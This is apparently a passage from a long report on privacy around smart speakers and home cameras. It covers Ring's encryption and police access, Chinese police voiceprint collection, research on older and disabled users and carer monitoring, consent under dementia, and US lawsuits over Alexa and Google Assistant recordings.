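Police with a warrant can obtain only data that the company has and can read. In August 2026 Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which limits how long Ring can read its customers' videos. It began introducing the system in September and plans to make it the default worldwide. TAKE covers video and sound from Ring's cameras and doorbells, but not the voice history of an Echo.

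Before TAKE, Ring's cloud services could access stored video by default. According to Ring's technical description, *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), the camera now encrypts video with a key that it replaces every five minutes. Ring gets a copy of each key but can unlock it only inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of its cloud that is supposed to release keys only for features the customer has turned on. Ring deletes its copies after 24 hours. If the customer opens a clip after that, the app sends Ring the key it needs to prepare the video, and Ring deletes that key when it has finished.

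Suppose a doorbell films a visitor on Monday night. On Tuesday morning Ring still has a copy of the key that decrypts the video, but by Wednesday it has only the encrypted file, which it cannot read, and unencrypted information such as the time of the recording. Police who want to see the visitor would then have to go to the owner or seize her phone.

It is less certain what police could get on Tuesday. Ring says that they will receive non-video information and encrypted files, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. But Ring's systems can still process the video that day, for instance to let the customer search it. A court might ask why the system can decrypt a video to search for a parcel but not for a suspect. Ring would presumably answer that the enclave does not allow it, and customers have to trust that Ring won't change this or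 be forced to.

Ring also offers end-to-end encryption, under which the company never receives a key. Only the customer's own apps and browsers can add Ring's cloud to the group of devices that hold the keys. Police would therefore get encrypted files from Ring even in the first 24 hours. The encryption is optional, and customers who choose it lose video search, written descriptions of what the camera saw, and the ability to give other people access.

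Amazon argues that TAKE gives customers most of this privacy while keeping the features they rely on. It compares Ring to a handyman who borrows a house key for a job and then returns it. The company's argument about defaults is reasonable, because a weaker protection that applies to every camera may keep more video from police than a stronger one that few people turn on.

Writing for EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) reply in *Cold TAKE* that TAKE may add a "speed bump" to getting full video but falls well short of the privacy people should demand from a home camera. Fight for the Future is more positive. Its campaign page *Ring = ICE* (ICE is the US immigration agency) calls TAKE a big improvement and a victory for people who had protested against Ring, though it still asks Americans to turn their cameras off at Halloween.

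These judgments conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. TAKE is clearly better than letting Ring read stored video indefinitely, but clearly weaker than never giving Ring a key. How much it matters depends on how quickly police act. Police who approach Ring after a week will get much less than before, whereas those who do so within hours may have more room to argue for access.

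Neither kind of encryption protects people from the account holder, who keeps the keys. A husband who holds the account can still watch his wife come and go. End-to-end encryption could give him more control, because she would lose any shared access she had.

Since Amazon withdrew local audio processing, no Echo setting keeps the audio of a request in the house, so the main protection against a later warrant is deleting the recording. The woman's partner also chooses how long the account keeps recordings. If police asked for her clinic reminder six months afterwards, they would find the recording under an 18-month setting, but probably not under a three-month one.

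### China's police voiceprint database

Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese police were recording people's voices for a national database. The Ministry of Public Security started the database in 2012 and chose the eastern province of Anhui as one of the pilot areas. By 2015, police there had collected 70,000 voiceprints. This was small compared with other national police databases, which held over a billion faces and DNA from 40 million people. Police databases linked each voiceprint to an identity number, which officers could use to find other records, including the person's ethnicity, home address and hotel stays.

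The organisation relied on tender documents, police reports and media coverage. Scientists who worked on the database said it was meant to identify speakers in recordings of crimes, and state media credited the technology with solving fraud and kidnapping cases. But police also took voiceprints from people with no reported link to a crime. Police at a station in Xuancheng, Anhui, said they were collecting voiceprints, fingerprints and blood from migrant workers to understand "the actual situation regarding the migrant population". Two police reports from Zhengzhou, in central China, described taking voiceprints from Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, who had moved there.

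In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, police bureaus bought voiceprint systems in 2016 after an official notice called for the collection of face images, voices and DNA. Passport applicants there had to give a voice sample. One police station reported that its officers had monthly quotas for collecting biometric data. Such quotas give officers a reason to record people who are not suspected of anything, though Human Rights Watch does not say how large the quotas were or how much of each had to be voice samples.

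iFlytek, a speech technology company based in Anhui, was the designated supplier for police in both Anhui and Xinjiang. It said it had helped the ministry build the database and could develop systems for Uyghur and Tibetan. In a pilot in Anhui, its technology monitored telephone calls as they happened. According to a Chinese news report, the system recognised a known swindler's voice while he was telling a woman how to transfer her money, and police cut off the call.

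Preventing fraud is a real benefit, but police could use the same system to search for a dissident's voice. A speech recognition expert told Human Rights Watch that, as of 2017, such a system could follow at most 50 phone lines at once when searching for one person. Even with a false match rate of 1%, comparing one recording with Anhui's 70,000 voiceprints would produce about 700 wrong matches. Human Rights Watch warned that Chinese courts convict more than 99% of defendants.

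Chinese law did little to restrict police surveillance. In serious cases, police could tap a suspect's phone without a court warrant if a supervisor approved. The criminal procedure law seemed to let police collect biometric samples only from people connected with a specific case. This suggests that collecting them from migrants was unlawful, but people had little chance of challenging the practice.

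### Purchases in Kashgar and American trade restrictions

In 2019, Reuters found a procurement notice from May 2016 that named an iFlytek subsidiary as the only supplier of 25 voiceprint collection systems to police in Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang. Reuters could not confirm that the company had delivered them.

It also found 31 other documents, dated from 2014 to 2018, that named the same subsidiary as a supplier to 25 police departments and the ministry. The ministry and eight of the departments confirmed that they had used the technology or were still using it. Five departments said they did not know about such contracts or were unsure, three declined to comment, and Reuters could not get an answer from the other nine. Most of the documents came from Anhui, so they are better evidence of ordinary policing there than of what happened in Kashgar.

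The closest thing to testimony from Xinjiang comes from Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who told Reuters about interviews in May 2018. Interviewees said they had to go to a police station and sing, tell a story or read aloud from a newspaper while a machine apparently recorded them. iFlytek would not say whether the machine was its own. It told Reuters that "some of the cooperation and content relates to security matters".

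In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put iFlytek on its Entity List, along with 27 other Chinese companies and government bodies, for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to anyone on the list. The listing can make it harder for iFlytek to get components and software, but it doesn't stop the company from selling to Chinese police. The procurement documents end in 2018, so they don't show how many voices the database held by 2026 or how police were using it.

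### Whether this involves household speakers

The voiceprints came from people standing in front of police equipment, and the live monitoring in Anhui was of phone calls. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Reuters describes police in Xinjiang listening through a home speaker.

iFlytek's consumer products are the nearest link. Its apps include a voice assistant for Android phones, and the company claimed 890 million users in 2017. Its privacy statement allowed it to give personal information to government departments that demanded it, and Chinese law required companies to provide "technical support" to security agencies. Police could therefore have asked for recordings from the assistant. Human Rights Watch considered it unclear how much customer data the company actually shared.

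American fears about immigration enforcement also go further than the evidence, and they concern cameras rather than speakers. In 2025, EFF wrote that it was "easy to imagine" police using Ring footage to find migrants or people who had had abortions. It had stronger evidence that police had used the footage to watch protesters. Fight for the Future points to Ring's partnership with Axon, a police technology company that has worked with US border authorities. None of this documents the use of a household speaker to find or deport a migrant.

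### How equal access can have unequal effects

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of residents and smart speakers, but police open 400 investigations a year in one and 100 in the other. If police request speaker recordings in one of every 50 investigations, the first neighbourhood will have eight requests a year and the second two, even if a judge applies the same standard to all ten. If police patrol the first neighbourhood more because of who lives there, its residents will also face more warrants for their recordings, even though no judge singled them out.

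Crowded housing can widen the gap, because a speaker in a flat shared by six people records more bystanders than a couple's speaker does, and each request for recordings therefore exposes more people who are not suspects. Some of them may also find it harder to correct a mistake. If software mishears a nanny's accent, police could receive a transcript containing words she never said, and she may not be able to afford a lawyer to insist on hearing the audio.

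The rule that protects content more than account details also suits some people better than others. Most customers would find a bedroom recording far more sensitive than their address, but for someone without legal status, the address may be the most dangerous information a company has. An agency can demand it with a subpoena, usually without a judge considering the reasons. Even if no demand comes, fear of one might lead that person to avoid speaking near an employer's Echo, or to decide against having one at home that could have helped them call an ambulance.

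## Older and disabled users: benefits and monitoring by carers

Calling for help is one of the best reasons for an older or disabled person to own a smart speaker. Someone who has fallen in the hallway may be unable to reach a phone but still able to say "Alexa, call for help". Voice control also lets a blind person set a timer without having to find the right button, and lets someone with arthritis switch off a lamp from bed. A speaker can remind people to take their tablets, play the songs they grew up with and phone a sister. Many of these people also depend on a relative or paid carer, who may have good reasons to check how they are and can often do so through the same device.

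### Control of the home by voice

In 2018, Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater published *Accessibility Came by Accident*, an early study of disabled people's use of voice assistants. As the title suggests, disabled people had found important uses for a product that Amazon sold to the general public. Researchers have since begun to install such products deliberately as assistive technology.

*Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence* (Ding, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports on a programme for 17 people who used powered wheelchairs. An occupational therapist helped each of them choose everyday tasks, recommended smart speakers and other devices, and gave up to eight training sessions. The equipment and installation cost $3,308 per person on average. Participants became able to do 95 of the 127 tasks without help, and another 24 took less help or effort.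 They rated their own performance at 2.6 out of 10 before the programme and 8.8 after it.

The study had no control group and relied on participants' own reports. These weaknesses matter less than they would in a study of mood, because someone who has been unable to reach a light switch for years is unlikely to start controlling the lights by chance. But the results come from the whole programme, including the therapist and the training, so a family that only buys a speaker should expect less benefit. Where voice control works, it can also increase privacy, because a woman who can turn off her own light no longer has to tell a carer when she is going to bed.

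Disabled people do not necessarily use voice assistants more than others. In *Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients*, a survey of 156 patients, 34% of those with a physical disability had never used a voice assistant, compared with 21% of the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) recruited 20 people, nine of whom had a voice assistant at home. Seven of those nine spoke to it, and only one of the seven said it always understood.

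Dementia can also make speech harder for software to recognise. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of 83 older adults reading Alexa commands. Whisper made about 14 more errors per 100 words for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition, after allowing for age and other differences. The gap was widest for commands that controlled lights and other devices. Whisper made no more errors for people with mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that sometimes precedes dementia, than for people with normal cognition. The study did not test Amazon's own speech recognition, and the larger of two Whisper models narrowed the gap, so a current assistant might do better.

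### Satisfaction and continued use

*Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* (Dino, Leinbach and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 studies using both numerical and interview data, and reports improvements in daily living, mood and social connection. Older people in the studies found the devices easy to use (95% to 97%), and in one result 65.2% chose to keep theirs when the research ended. However, participants complained of technical problems, cost and poor privacy.

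Eight of the studies scored 100% on a standard checklist of research quality, eight scored 80% and four scored 60%. The checklist has different criteria for each study design, so a careful interview study can get full marks without being able to show that a speaker made anyone less lonely. Three-quarters of the studies recruited healthy older adults, and the most common sample size was 11 to 20. Dino and colleagues acknowledge that some studies had no control group or standard outcome measure.

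*Like another human being in the room* (Astell and Clayton, 2024), a study of very old people in supported accommodation, takes its title from one participant's description of a speaker. The housing provider ran the programme with a technology company. The remark is good evidence that the participant valued the device's company, but a person can enjoy talking to a speaker and still be lonely.

Kim (2021), in *Exploring How Older Adults Use a Smart Speaker–Based Voice Assistant*, introduced an Echo to 18 people aged 74 and over in an assisted-living facility. They liked being able to speak to it but soon had trouble phrasing commands, and their first impression was that it offered little benefit beyond convenience.

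### Trials of health and loneliness

Randomized trials give the best evidence on health, but few compare a smart speaker with no speaker. In *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 34 people who lived alone received Alexa devices. Over 12 weeks, their average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a four-point scale. However, the study had no group without a speaker, because both groups had Alexa and differed only in whether their device had a screen. The daily routines also included phone calls to people the participants already knew, which may have helped more than the assistant did.

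*Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. The study randomly assigned 50 older people with chronic pain to personalised or standard Alexa routines, such as meditation, music and jokes. The personalised group started 75% of its scheduled routines and the standard group 60%. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, loneliness fell significantly in the personalised group and depression scores fell in both. This suggests that personalised routines may work better than standard ones, but not that using Alexa is better than not using it.

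South Korean studies have been larger but not randomised. In a study of 291 older people living alone, frequent speaker users became less lonely over two months, though reviews differ on whether their depression also improved. People who were lonelier at the start used the speaker more, so frequent users may have had more room to improve. *Can healthcare apps and smart speakers improve the health behavior and depression* gave participants a health app and wearable devices, then compared those who accepted a speaker with those who declined. Dietary variety improved more among those with a speaker, but changes in depression and the other five health behaviours did not differ between the groups.

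*Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* (Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial. It included 269 people aged 60 or over, all with chronic pain and at least three other conditions. They were randomly assigned to use a health programme called ElderTree on a Google smart display (a smart speaker with a screen), to use it on a laptop, or to receive only their usual care. After eight months, the groups did not differ significantly in how pain affected their lives or in their psychological and social quality of life. Participants given the laptop used ElderTree more often and liked it better than those given the smart display.

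The trial tested one health programme, and the display, which the researchers chose in 2020, had poor dictation. Google also withdrew a function the programme needed, which cut the trial short for eight people. A newer assistant might do better. The results do not show whether the display helped people turn on a lamp or call an ambulance, but they weaken the claim that older people benefit more from a health programme simply because they can speak to it.

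Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Depression fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The result for loneliness was too uncertain to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. Most of the trials used robots or cognitive training. The only one with a voice assistant appears to be the trial by Shade and colleagues, in which the comparison group also had Alexa. The evidence that a smart speaker helps an older person control the lights is therefore much better than the evidence that it makes them less lonely.

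### How help becomes monitoring

To measure how much participants used Alexa, Jones and colleagues extracted every command and reply from their Amazon accounts. The participants had consented to this, but a relative who read the same record would see when the participant got up, what they listened to and whom they phoned.

| What the speaker does | How it helps | What a carer may learn |
|---|---|---|
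| Turns on a light | The person does not have to reach a switch | When the person gets up and perhaps which room they are in |
| Gives a medication reminder | The person is less likely to forget a dose | The medicine and the time, but not whether the person took it |
| Answers health questions | The person can find information without typing | Symptoms and worries, if the carer can read the history |
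| Connects a call without anyone touching it | The person can get help or company | With Drop In, anything audible in the room |

Health questions made up 91 of the 234 interactions in Kim's study. Participants asked them in front of other residents and a researcher, and might have asked about more sensitive problems if they had been alone.

Amazon has built services for people caring for relatives. Amazon's *Alexa can now help make the remote caregiving experience easier* introduced Care Hub, which showed them a relative's activity and could alert them if there was none. According to MobiHealthNews' *Amazon releases new Alexa features allowing families to monitor seniors living alone*, Care Hub showed that someone was using Alexa for entertainment, but not which song they had chosen or what they had said. Digital Trends reported that it also showed which room the person was in.

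Amazon's *Alexa Together launches to help customers remotely care for loved ones* described a later service that could notify relatives of the older person's first interaction each day. The older person could also choose to let relatives manage some settings remotely. Up to ten carers could take part, according to Amazon's *Alexa Together is helping bridge the miles between families*.

Showing carers when someone used the device, but not what they said, was a sensible compromise. A daughter can know that her father is up without knowing that he asked about incontinence. But if she set up his Echo on her own account, she can open the full history of his requests. And a suspicious relative could learn from even the limited feed that he was awake at 3 a.m.

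Care homes and health services can have similar access. A care home that registers the speakers in residents' rooms becomes the account holder and could read their histories, though none of the studies above documents this. In research involving health services, Landucci and colleagues required participants to agree that their doctors could be sent reports on their health tracking. Quinn, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy and Smart Speakers in Research With Older Adults*, warn that such projects can also leave traces of people's data with app developers and other companies. A patient who agrees to share her pain scores with a doctor may not expect companies to hold traces of them too.

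### Monitors that listen without a wake word

Sensi, an American company, sells care agencies a microphone device that monitors older people at home around the clock. The company advertises audio clips, transcripts and alerts about problems, along with "insights on caregiver-client dynamics". The device therefore monitors paid carers too.

Sensi's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the system as "triggered only upon detecting anomalies". But according to Longreads (2026), Steven Blum, a writer who installed one for his 86-year-old father, wrote that it recorded coughs, toilet flushes and "even snippets of private conversations". The accounts are partly compatible, because software has to analyse ordinary sounds to find unusual ones, and a cough may count as unusual. Still, "triggered only" could lead a family to think the device ignores everything else.

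Blum's father found Sensi "pretty weird" but "worth it", according to The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home*. His son had asked for his consent, though Blum questions whether someone of that age can fully grasp what such a system does. Unlike a smart speaker, Sensi is useful because it responds to sounds that nobody addressed to it, so someone who understands an Echo could easily misunderstand Sensi.

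### Detecting cognitive decline from everyday requests

Everyday voice commands, such as a request for the weather, can also be used in medical testing. In *Cog-TiPRO*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected Alexa commands from 15 older people at home over 18 months, averaging about 47 a week per person. A short cognitive test at the start indicated mild cognitive impairment in eight of them.

For each month, one model turned the recordings into numbers describing features such as pitch and rhythm. A language model summarised signs of decline in the transcripts, such as hesitation or simpler wording, and another model turned the summaries into numbers. A final model used the changes in both sets of numbers from month to month to predict whether the person was impaired. The researchers trained the system on 14 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every participant.

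The best version was right 73.8% of the time, or for about 11 of the 15 people. Labelling everyone as impaired would have been right 53% of the time. With so few participants, the true accuracy could be anywhere from under 50% to about 90%. Picking the best of more than 30 combinations of methods also probably inflated the result. If 20 of 100 users were impaired, a system with 74% accuracy for both groups would flag about 15 of the impaired users, along with 21 healthy people.

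Cohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which software detected dementia more accurately from transcripts with speech recognition errors than from corrected ones. The errors that stop a voice assistant from turning on a light for a woman with dementia could therefore help someone else identify her condition.

Better detection of dementia and mild cognitive impairment could do a lot of good. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* reports that about 39.5% of dementia cases in older adults go undiagnosed, and that only 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment have a formal diagnosis. An early warning can give someone time to seek treatment and make plans, but it could also lead a relative to take over the person's bank account or an insurer to refuse them cover.

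The setting in which people give this information matters. *CognoSpeak* (Pahar, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents an online assessment in which a virtual agent asks questions and records the answers. The person knows when the test begins and can decline it. With everyday Alexa commands, each request to turn on a lamp could be part of the test. Using an existing command history as a cognitive test would be a clear case of function creep, whether a company or a relative did it. Qi and colleagues' participants had agreed to the study, and the study does not show that Amazon diagnoses its customers.

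### What older people accept

Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems*, surveyed 55 patients they had recruited for research on detecting early cognitive decline. The patients' average age was 73, and 53% had mild cognitive impairment. Most believed that companies used their data with consent (71%) and stored it properly (67%). But only 43% were comfortable with daily activity monitoring, 85% thought the data needed strong protection, and 71% wanted new privacy rules.

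Spangler and colleagues concluded that older adults did not have significant privacy concerns about voice assistants. The figures fit better with a mix of trust in current practice and unease about monitoring. People can also believe that a company has their consent without knowing what they agreed to. Those who volunteer for a study of voice assistants may be more comfortable with the devices than others their age.

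*User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance Among Adults* (Percy Campbell, Buchan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of people aged 50 and over. Thirteen discussed privacy concerns, and nine found enthusiasm about safety. People were generally more comfortable with motion sensors than with cameras or smart speakers. Some were happy to share the data with family, while members of one British group preferred to share it with health professionals. The review covers research up to October 2021, so it doesn't include attitudes to newer assistants.

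In one of the British studies, most participants forgot that the sensors were there. The sensors may not have bothered them, but people cannot object to monitoring they have forgotten. In a Dutch study, one woman had the technology removed from her home. She had a harmless habit of standing in the hallway, which set off an alarm and alerted staff each time.

### Independence and human care

The argument for monitoring is strongest when the alternative is a care home. Most people prefer to live at home, and doing so can cost far less than institutional care, as KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* points out. Paid carers are also scarce. Participants in the Dutch study generally preferred sensors to an institution, where they expected restrictions on visitors and less privacy. A man whose daughter learns from his speaker only that he is awake may have much more privacy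 than he would with staff coming into his room.

Monitoring can also continue when no carer is available. Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia* compares it to a carer's watchful eyes that never "take breaks or look away". Constant monitoring could help a person who falls at night, but only if someone receives the alert and can come.

A friend of Blum's objected to monitoring by saying, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." Almost any device seems acceptable compared with a care home, and an older person who must choose between monitoring and a care home is not choosing freely. Others can pressure her without threatening her, for example if her son says he can't sleep for worrying, or if an agency makes a monitor part of its standard service.

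Monitoring could also replace some of the care it is meant to support. Amazon presented its inactivity alerts as a reminder to call, but a daughter who can see that her father is up may decide not to. A carer who visits to check that he has taken his medication might notice an empty fridge and stay for tea. Replacing such visits with a device saves money, which gives care agencies and insurers a reason to do it.

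Dino and colleagues found that speakers complemented human contact rather than replacing it, but most of the studies they reviewed were small, and people may behave differently once researchers have left. The fear that these devices will lead to less human care is therefore plausible but not well documented. Researchers could test it by counting visits and calls before and after families install a monitor. Until they do, a family or care service that claims to be extending someone's independence should be able to show that she still gets the visits she wants and could refuse the device without losing her care.

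### Consent when capacity fluctuates

Dementia makes it harder to refuse monitoring, and trials often leave out the people most affected. Landucci and colleagues excluded anyone with a dementia diagnosis, Shade and colleagues excluded people with memory loss, and Jones and colleagues assessed whether each participant could consent. These safeguards protected people who might not have understood the research, but they also mean that the evidence of benefit is weakest for the people who have the most difficulty consenting.

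Suppose a man of 84 with early dementia lives alone. In the mornings he can usually follow an explanation, but by evening he is often confused. His daughter wants an alert if he has not spoken to his Echo by ten o'clock. She also wants to use Drop In whenever she is worried, and to try a service that analyses his voice for signs of decline.

In England and Wales, capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is specific to a decision and a time. A person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Someone who can retain the information only for a short period may still have capacity. Neither the man's diagnosis nor his confusion in the evenings therefore settles whether he can consent.

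His daughter should ask him in the morning, and about each function separately. She shows him the alert on her phone, and he explains in his own words that she will know if he has not got up, and agrees to it. He refuses Drop In because he talks to himself and doesn't want her to hear. When she describes the voice analysis, he says "fine", but he thinks it will help Alexa understand him better. He has not understood that it might produce a judgment about his memory, so his answer is not valid consent.

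Three weeks later, he is frightened by Alexa's voice in the evening and unplugs the speaker. His fear is real, and unplugging it may be the only way he can object at that moment. His daughter could argue that he made his decision when he was thinking clearly, and that the alert helps him stay at home as he wants. She can leave the speaker off overnight, since the alert is only for the morning, and tell him the next day what happened. If he still wants the alert, she can plug the speaker in again. If he keeps unplugging it, she should stop relying on his earlier agreement and phone him at ten instead.

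The decision would be harder if he had started going out alone on winter nights. If he could no longer understand the danger, the law would require whoever decided for him to act in his best interests, consider his past and present wishes, and look for a less restrictive option. A sensor on the front door could alert his daughter when he went out, without recording anything he said.

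## Consent of children, guests and others who did not buy the device

The daughter asked her father about each function of his Echo separately. Nobody asked the neighbour who comes for coffee on Tuesdays, although the same microphones can pick up her voice. Most bystanders aren't asked either, because the company asks for agreement when somebody sets up the device, and that person usually answers alone.

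Under Amazon's terms, the person who registers an Alexa device accepts them on behalf of "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". This is partly reasonable, since hosts decide what goes in their own homes, nobody expects them to get written consent from every guest, and parents agree to many things for their children. But owning a speaker does not give a host the right to consent for her guests to the collection of what they say near it. A guest may not have noticed the speaker, and if she has, her only way to refuse may be to leave. A child or a dependent wife can't leave. The account holder's interests may also conflict with those of the others. For example, a husband who plans to read his wife's requests should not be the one who agrees to their collection on her behalf.

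### Why the consumer claim in Garner failed

In the *Garner* order of March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington treated account holders and other residents very differently. For their first claim, under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, the plaintiffs had to show that Amazon had done something unfair or deceptive and that they had lost business or property they would not have lost otherwise.

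Much of the claim failed because Amazon had disclosed what it was doing. It told customers at registration that false wakes could happen, and the plaintiffs could not identify a misleading statement about how often they occurred. The plaintiffs also complained that hundreds of employees had access to Alexa data, but they could not identify a promise that Amazon had broken by allowing this. *Gray v. Amazon.com*, the class action that followed the audit of Alexa advertising, had failed on similar grounds. A judge dismissed it in 2023 because Amazon's policies allowed the practice, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024.

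The claim failed even though Judge Lasnik assumed that Amazon had misled people about false wakes for a time. The plaintiffs said that Amazon's use of the resulting recordings had deprived them of valuable voice data for which it should have paid, and he assumed that the law would recognise such a loss. But they offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so they could not show that the disclosures had caused the loss.

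A customer who registers a speaker without reading the terms is still bound by them, but if the terms are misleading, she will struggle to sue because she didn't read them. Kaeli Garner, after whom the case is named, had registered a device. Lasnik held that she had accepted Amazon's terms and dismissed her separate claim under the wiretap laws, which restrict the secret recording of conversations.

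### Ms Tesoriero and her husband's Alexa

A court allowed part of Lorlie Tesoriero's wiretap claim to proceed. Her husband had bought and set up the couple's Alexa device. She used it, chose how it should address her, and created a voice profile so that it would handle her accent better.

Amazon argued that her husband had registered the device as her agent and that his agreement therefore bound her. It relied on her statement that she was not technical and left such things to him. Lasnik pointed out that she had been explaining who unboxed and assembled the device, and that this did not necessarily authorise her husband to accept a contract for her. The same argument succeeded against Michael McNealy, a plaintiff from New Hampshire. He had bought the first device with his wife, let her use his name for anything to do with electronic equipment, and asked her to set up functions for him. Both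 results depended on what one spouse had authorised the other to do, and marriage alone was not enough.

The clause about "all other persons" did not help Amazon either. Under Washington law, someone who knowingly takes the benefits of a contract can't avoid its burdens. But Tesoriero based her claims on wiretap laws, which protect her whether or not her husband signed a contract. Lasnik added that using an appliance somebody else bought does not imply awareness of the terms the buyer accepted. Alexa does not require a login, so Tesoriero had not presented herself as the account holder by talking to it.

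The remaining question was whether she had consented through her own behaviour. In *State v. Townsend*, a 2002 case about emails and online chat, the Washington Supreme Court had decided that people consent to recording if they know their messages will be recorded and send them anyway. Lasnik accepted that this covers requests to Alexa, which can work only by recording them. But it does not fit a false wake, when the people talking are not trying to use any technology.

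Suppose that in 2020 Tesoriero asks Alexa for the weather, then talks to her husband about a debt, and something he says wakes the device. She has consented to the recording of her question, but not of the conversation about the debt unless she knew that Alexa could be woken by accident and record it. Amazon had not proved that she knew. It never required her to read its policies, and Lasnik did not accept that their existence "somewhere on the internet" gave her notice.

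### When knowledge counts as consent

Once the lawsuit began in 2021, Tesoriero clearly knew about false wakes, yet she kept using the device and living near it. Lasnik ruled that she had therefore consented to any later false wakes. If the conversation about the debt had taken place in 2022, she would have no claim under Washington law.

This is reasonable for somebody who could have unplugged the speaker. It is much less reasonable for a woman whose husband would be furious if she did, or for a live-in nanny who has already asked her employer to move it. Both might know what the device can do and still have no real choice about living with it. Tesoriero did not claim to be in such a position, so Lasnik did not need to decide whether knowledge counts as consent when a person cannot act on it. Tesoriero had also used the device, and a court might treat a cleaner who never speaks to Alexa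 differently.

Under the ruling, bystanders also have reasons both for and against finding out more. If Amazon printed a warning about false wakes on every Echo, visitors could lower their voices or ask the host to turn off the microphone, but those who read the warning and stayed might find it harder to sue.

Amazon made two other arguments about the Washington statute, which prohibits recording private conversations. It said that Alexa was not designed to record conversations between members of a household. Lasnik replied that Alexa was designed to record speech, and that recording it by accident made no difference. Amazon also argued that recordings from false wakes are too short or garbled to count as conversations. Lasnik thought this might be true of some, but that someone would have to review them one by one.

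Federal law may offer bystanders less protection, since it generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation has consented beforehand. Amazon might argue that Tesoriero's husband consented for both of them when he registered the device, at least for conversations he took part in. Lasnik did not decide this, and he left for trial the question of whether Amazon, which knew how often false wakes happened, had intercepted conversations intentionally.

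The order allows Tesoriero to continue with her state and federal claims about false wakes. Ricky Babani in Florida and Caron Watkins in Maryland can also continue with theirs, under federal law and their own states' laws. The order does not find that Amazon broke the law. Lasnik had earlier refused to let people who had not registered a device sue as a class, because too many questions, such as what each of them knew, needed separate answers. The three therefore have to sue as individuals, which few people will do over a handful of accidental recordings.

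### The Illinois voiceprint class

Illinois has a specific biometric data law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Varona (2025) reported in *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class* that a federal judge allowed two people to represent roughly 1.2 million others in a lawsuit over Alexa voiceprints. The class consists of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon has created a voiceprint since June 2014.

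According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Amazon asked enrollees for permission to "create, use, improve, and store your Voice ID". The plaintiffs say this was not enough because the prompts never used the words "voiceprint" or "biometric identifier". They also accuse Amazon of profiting from the voiceprints and disclosing them without consent.

The judge could certify this class because its members had all enrolled in the same way and received the same information, whereas the bystanders in *Garner* had each learned different things in different ways. The lawsuit therefore suits people who deliberately enrolled. A child or partner who enrolled on somebody else's account could be included, since membership depends on whose voice Amazon modelled, not on who bought the Echo. A guest whose voice Alexa only heard could not be included unless Amazon had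 also made a voiceprint of her.

The judge rejected the lead plaintiff, Gundersen, as a representative because he enrolled years after the lawsuit began, when he should have known that he was creating a voiceprint. But the judge did not disqualify the others for continuing to use the feature.

The law provides for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Amazon acknowledged about 1.18 million enrolments from Illinois billing addresses between 2017 and 2023, so even one negligent violation per enrolment would come to nearly $1.2 billion. As of the November 2025 podcast, no court had decided whether Amazon had violated the law. The Duane Morris lawyers expected Amazon to argue that a voice ID is not a voiceprint under the Illinois law, and to try to appeal against the certification.

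### The Google and Apple settlements

On 13 October 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman approved a $68 million settlement over recordings by Google Assistant, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. The lawsuit began in July 2019, and about 1.49 million people filed claims. Freeman overruled all seven objections but still had to enter a formal judgment before anyone could receive money.

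The Google Assistant settlement includes some people who never bought or registered a device. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, it covers Google Assistant users, and people who share a home with them, if Google obtained their speech through a false wake or disclosed it to an outside reviewer. A live-in nanny recorded by her employer's speaker would probably qualify, but a cleaner who lives elsewhere would not.

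Buyers get considerably more than people who were only recorded. A buyer's claim earns four points for each Google device bought, up to three devices, while a claim for being recorded earns one point. A man who bought three speakers would get twelve points, and his wife, whose conversations they recorded, would get one. Rijo gives expected payments of $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for people who were only recorded. The difference probably reflects the strength of each group's legal case more than the harm it suffered. In 2022, the court allowed only buyers to sue as a class and refused to certify a class of people recorded through false wakes.

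A household member who did nothing by the deadline of 27 August 2026 receives no payment and gives up the right to sue Google over the same recordings. Google's customers could receive an email with a code for claiming, but someone who only lived with a customer might never have heard of the settlement and so have lost a legal claim without knowing about it. Children can receive payments only if a parent or guardian files for them.

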